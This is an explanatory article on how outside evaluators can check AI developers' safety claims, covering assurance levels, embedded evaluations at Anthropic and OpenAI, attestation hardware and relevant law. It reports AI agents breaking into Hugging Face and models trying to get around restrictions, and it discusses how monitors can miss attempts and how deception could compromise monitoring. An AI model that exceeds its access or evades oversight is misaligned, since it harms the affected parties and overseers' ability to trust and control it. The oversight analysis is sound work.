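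Reasoning records and logs let an evaluator check claims about what a model does without being asked. Anthropic, for example, reported that its models tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An evaluator with the logs could check how many completions this figure covers and read some that the monitor didn't flag. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor missed such attempts in fewer than 0.01% of unflagged completions, the evaluator would need to read about 30,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no attempts.

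Few teams can read that much. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission in the report that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment was significantly worse than human researchers'. Even reading all the logs wouldn't show whether the shop had wanted a given refund.

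Evaluators with staff-level access, which can include interviews and internal documents, can check how the developer produced its evidence. They might learn that the developer ran ten tests and published one, or changed the definition of failure after seeing the results. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots." But an evaluator inside OpenAI has no special access to the company that makes the shop's mail connector, or to the software the shop wrote itself. Even with full access to a developer, evaluators can't confirm that the assistant works safely in a setup nobody has tested.

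### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. A level describes how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical length and access | What an audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
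|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API, written reasoning, safety classifiers on or off, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic safeguard failures | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, interviews, all safeguards removable | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
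| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, changes that invalidate earlier findings | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

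The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for claims about tools. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, checks whether the results are cherry-picked, and verifies that the audited model is the one customers get.

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. A small shop could not afford a $600,000 audit, but split among 10,000 customers, it would cost $60 each. Each customer would learn something about the model and its safeguards, though each would still use the model with its own combination of tools.

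When the proposal came out, only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if developers and others invested soon. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on evidence that included five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

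Most assessments at the end of 2025 fell well short of this standard. They tested products only once, although developers kept changing them, and they concentrated on models, paying little attention to safeguards or company practice. Evaluators worked under confidential contracts and depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. System cards often left out the evaluation methods, and some didn't name the evaluators. Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more assessments being done. The gaps they describe are nonetheless easy to find in system cards.

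### Why developers limit access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that other details, such as how the company trains its models, are commercially sensitive. These concerns have some basis. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. They add that privacy law and export controls restrict who may see certain material, and that an auditor who works for several competitors could carry information between them.

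The same facts can be both trade secrets and evidence of risk. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this overlap has led to disputes and redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Other industries handle comparable secrets by letting a small team read them on secure devices or in a closed room. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar methods for AI. These methods protect the information but don't require the developer to approve the conclusions or choose whom the auditor interviews.

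Secrecy is also harder to justify for most claims about tools than for questions about training. To check the shop's claim, an evaluator needs the harness, the filter settings, the test cases and the run records. Publishing a filter's exact weaknesses would help attackers, but an evaluator can report how often the filter failed without describing how to get past it.

### The new arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

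In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. In November, OpenAI agreed to what it calls embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of three of these arrangements appear in Reuters' report, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

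| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control, and whether anyone could detect it | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; only staff whom OpenAI authorizes | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
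| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them publicly | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with restrictions on what staff said | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about internal-only models |

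METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged that the training assessment covers less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

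At least two of the evaluators have less of a financial conflict of interest than many auditors do. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and tokens. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the workspace. A developer can still put pressure on evaluators, because it chooses them and can decline to invite them back.

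The rule on what Apollo can report from conversations with staff may have a large effect. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI dropped a test after bad results, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, but readers might know only that something is missing, not what it is.

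OpenAI can also request publication delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A short delay gives a company time to repair a flaw before attackers read about it. But a finding about the current model may be of little use to a buyer if it appears after the next release, and both companies release new models every few months.

Anthropic's terms are stronger than OpenAI's for METR, but not for every evaluator. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to that. Von Arx points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen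 its relationships with assessors over time.

Some of the terms let readers judge how much the limits matter. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused, and will give the unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied internal models and those models' raw reasoning for the report. Without such a statement, a heavily redacted report would be much harder to interpret.

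None of these arrangements is designed to test customers' plugins, connectors or MCP servers. OpenAI's first phase focuses on training and internal use. METR could learn a lot about agents' conduct from incidents inside Anthropic, but it can't examine the customer data that would show how they behave in a shop. Apollo's work may show whether a model would deliberately evade a safeguard, and Transluce's may show whether OpenAI's tests would detect it. Both are relevant to an agent that exceeds its authority, but neither measures how often the assistant looks up the wrong customer or obeys a malicious email.

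### Proving that a test took place

Cryptography and special hardware can let a developer prove that a specific test ran on a specific model without showing the model to anyone. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if even one of the model's numbers changes. The evaluator does the same for the test program. The model and test program then run inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The enclave signs a statement containing the two fingerprints and the score, and anyone can check the signature.

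The enclave slows the model down very little. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) reports a loss of less than 7% for typical requests to language models. Setting up such a test is harder. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on the same type of chip, but it involved only small systems that no customer used.

The signature is also only as trustworthy as the hardware. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge such statements with equipment that cost less than $1,000. This is a serious weakness because the company under test often controls the servers.

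A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by relying on mathematics instead of trusted chips. It shows that a hidden model produced a given output without revealing the model, but it takes a long time to compute. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports taking up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. If the shop's assistant called such a model four times for each of 473 test emails, and each call needed one proof, the proofs would take 473 hours at 15 minutes each, or almost 20 days. The best current models are probably far larger and would take longer to prove, although faster methods and more machines would shorten the wait.

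Both methods work less well for testing agents than for testing a model on a list of questions. The mail connector runs on another company's server, outside the enclave, so the signed statement can record what the connector returned but can't prove which version of it was running. The evaluator could put simulated tools inside the enclave, though this would make the test less realistic. A developer could also run a test twenty times and publish the best signed result, unless it has to register every run in advance. And a valid proof that a harmless model passed a test doesn't show that customers get that model. To show that, the public service would have to supply the same fingerprint with its answers.

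### What the law requires

US law requires a developer to have evidence for its objective claims, but not to publish it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the Commission's 1984 policy statement on advertising, a company needs a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends on the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts consider reasonable. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, with a phrase such as "tests show", the company must have at least that much. Companies don't need evidence for vague praise that no reasonable buyer would treat as fact, which gives them a reason to use phrases like "built for trust" instead of stating a failure rate.

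The Commission applied this rule to an AI product in 2025. Workado had advertised that its software was 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text. The Commission alleged that Workado had developed the underlying model for academic writing, and that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general content. The Commission's final order bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence. A developer that tests an agent with three of its own connectors and advertises the result for "all your apps" would be overgeneralizing in a similar way. However, the Commission usually acts after an advertisement appears, so the absence of a case doesn't show that a developer has evidence for its claims.

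The EU's AI Act has direct rules on accuracy and robustness only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it. These systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors from interacting with people or other systems, which would cover a failing connector, and must resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. An assistant that answers questions about parcels would probably not count as high-risk.

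These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, backed new start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. They must give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, including, where relevant, how it interacts with outside software. A business that buys access to a model and builds its own agent can therefore ask for this information, but it has no general right to see a failure rate for its own combination of tools. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them,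 including with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, evaluate it and fine its developer.

California's law on leading AI developers, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The largest developers must also not misrepresent whether they follow their own published safety plans. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The law defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so it would not cover a false claim that an assistant never sends a refund to the wrong customer. California's general ban on false advertising could still apply to that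 claim if the company knew, or should have known, it was false.

State officials can also sue over a company's conduct. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control." A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that no evaluator has seen. That would take time, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

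No federal law requires the outside audits that the White House has announced. Companies made voluntary commitments in the White House's September 2026 Accord on Super Intelligence, and both Anthropic and OpenAI link their new arrangements with evaluators to the accord. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before the standards exist.

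A company can miss either date without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a promise. But if it advertises that an outside auditor has found its agents safe with other companies' tools, the Federal Trade Commission can ask for the evidence, as it can for any other factual claim in advertising.
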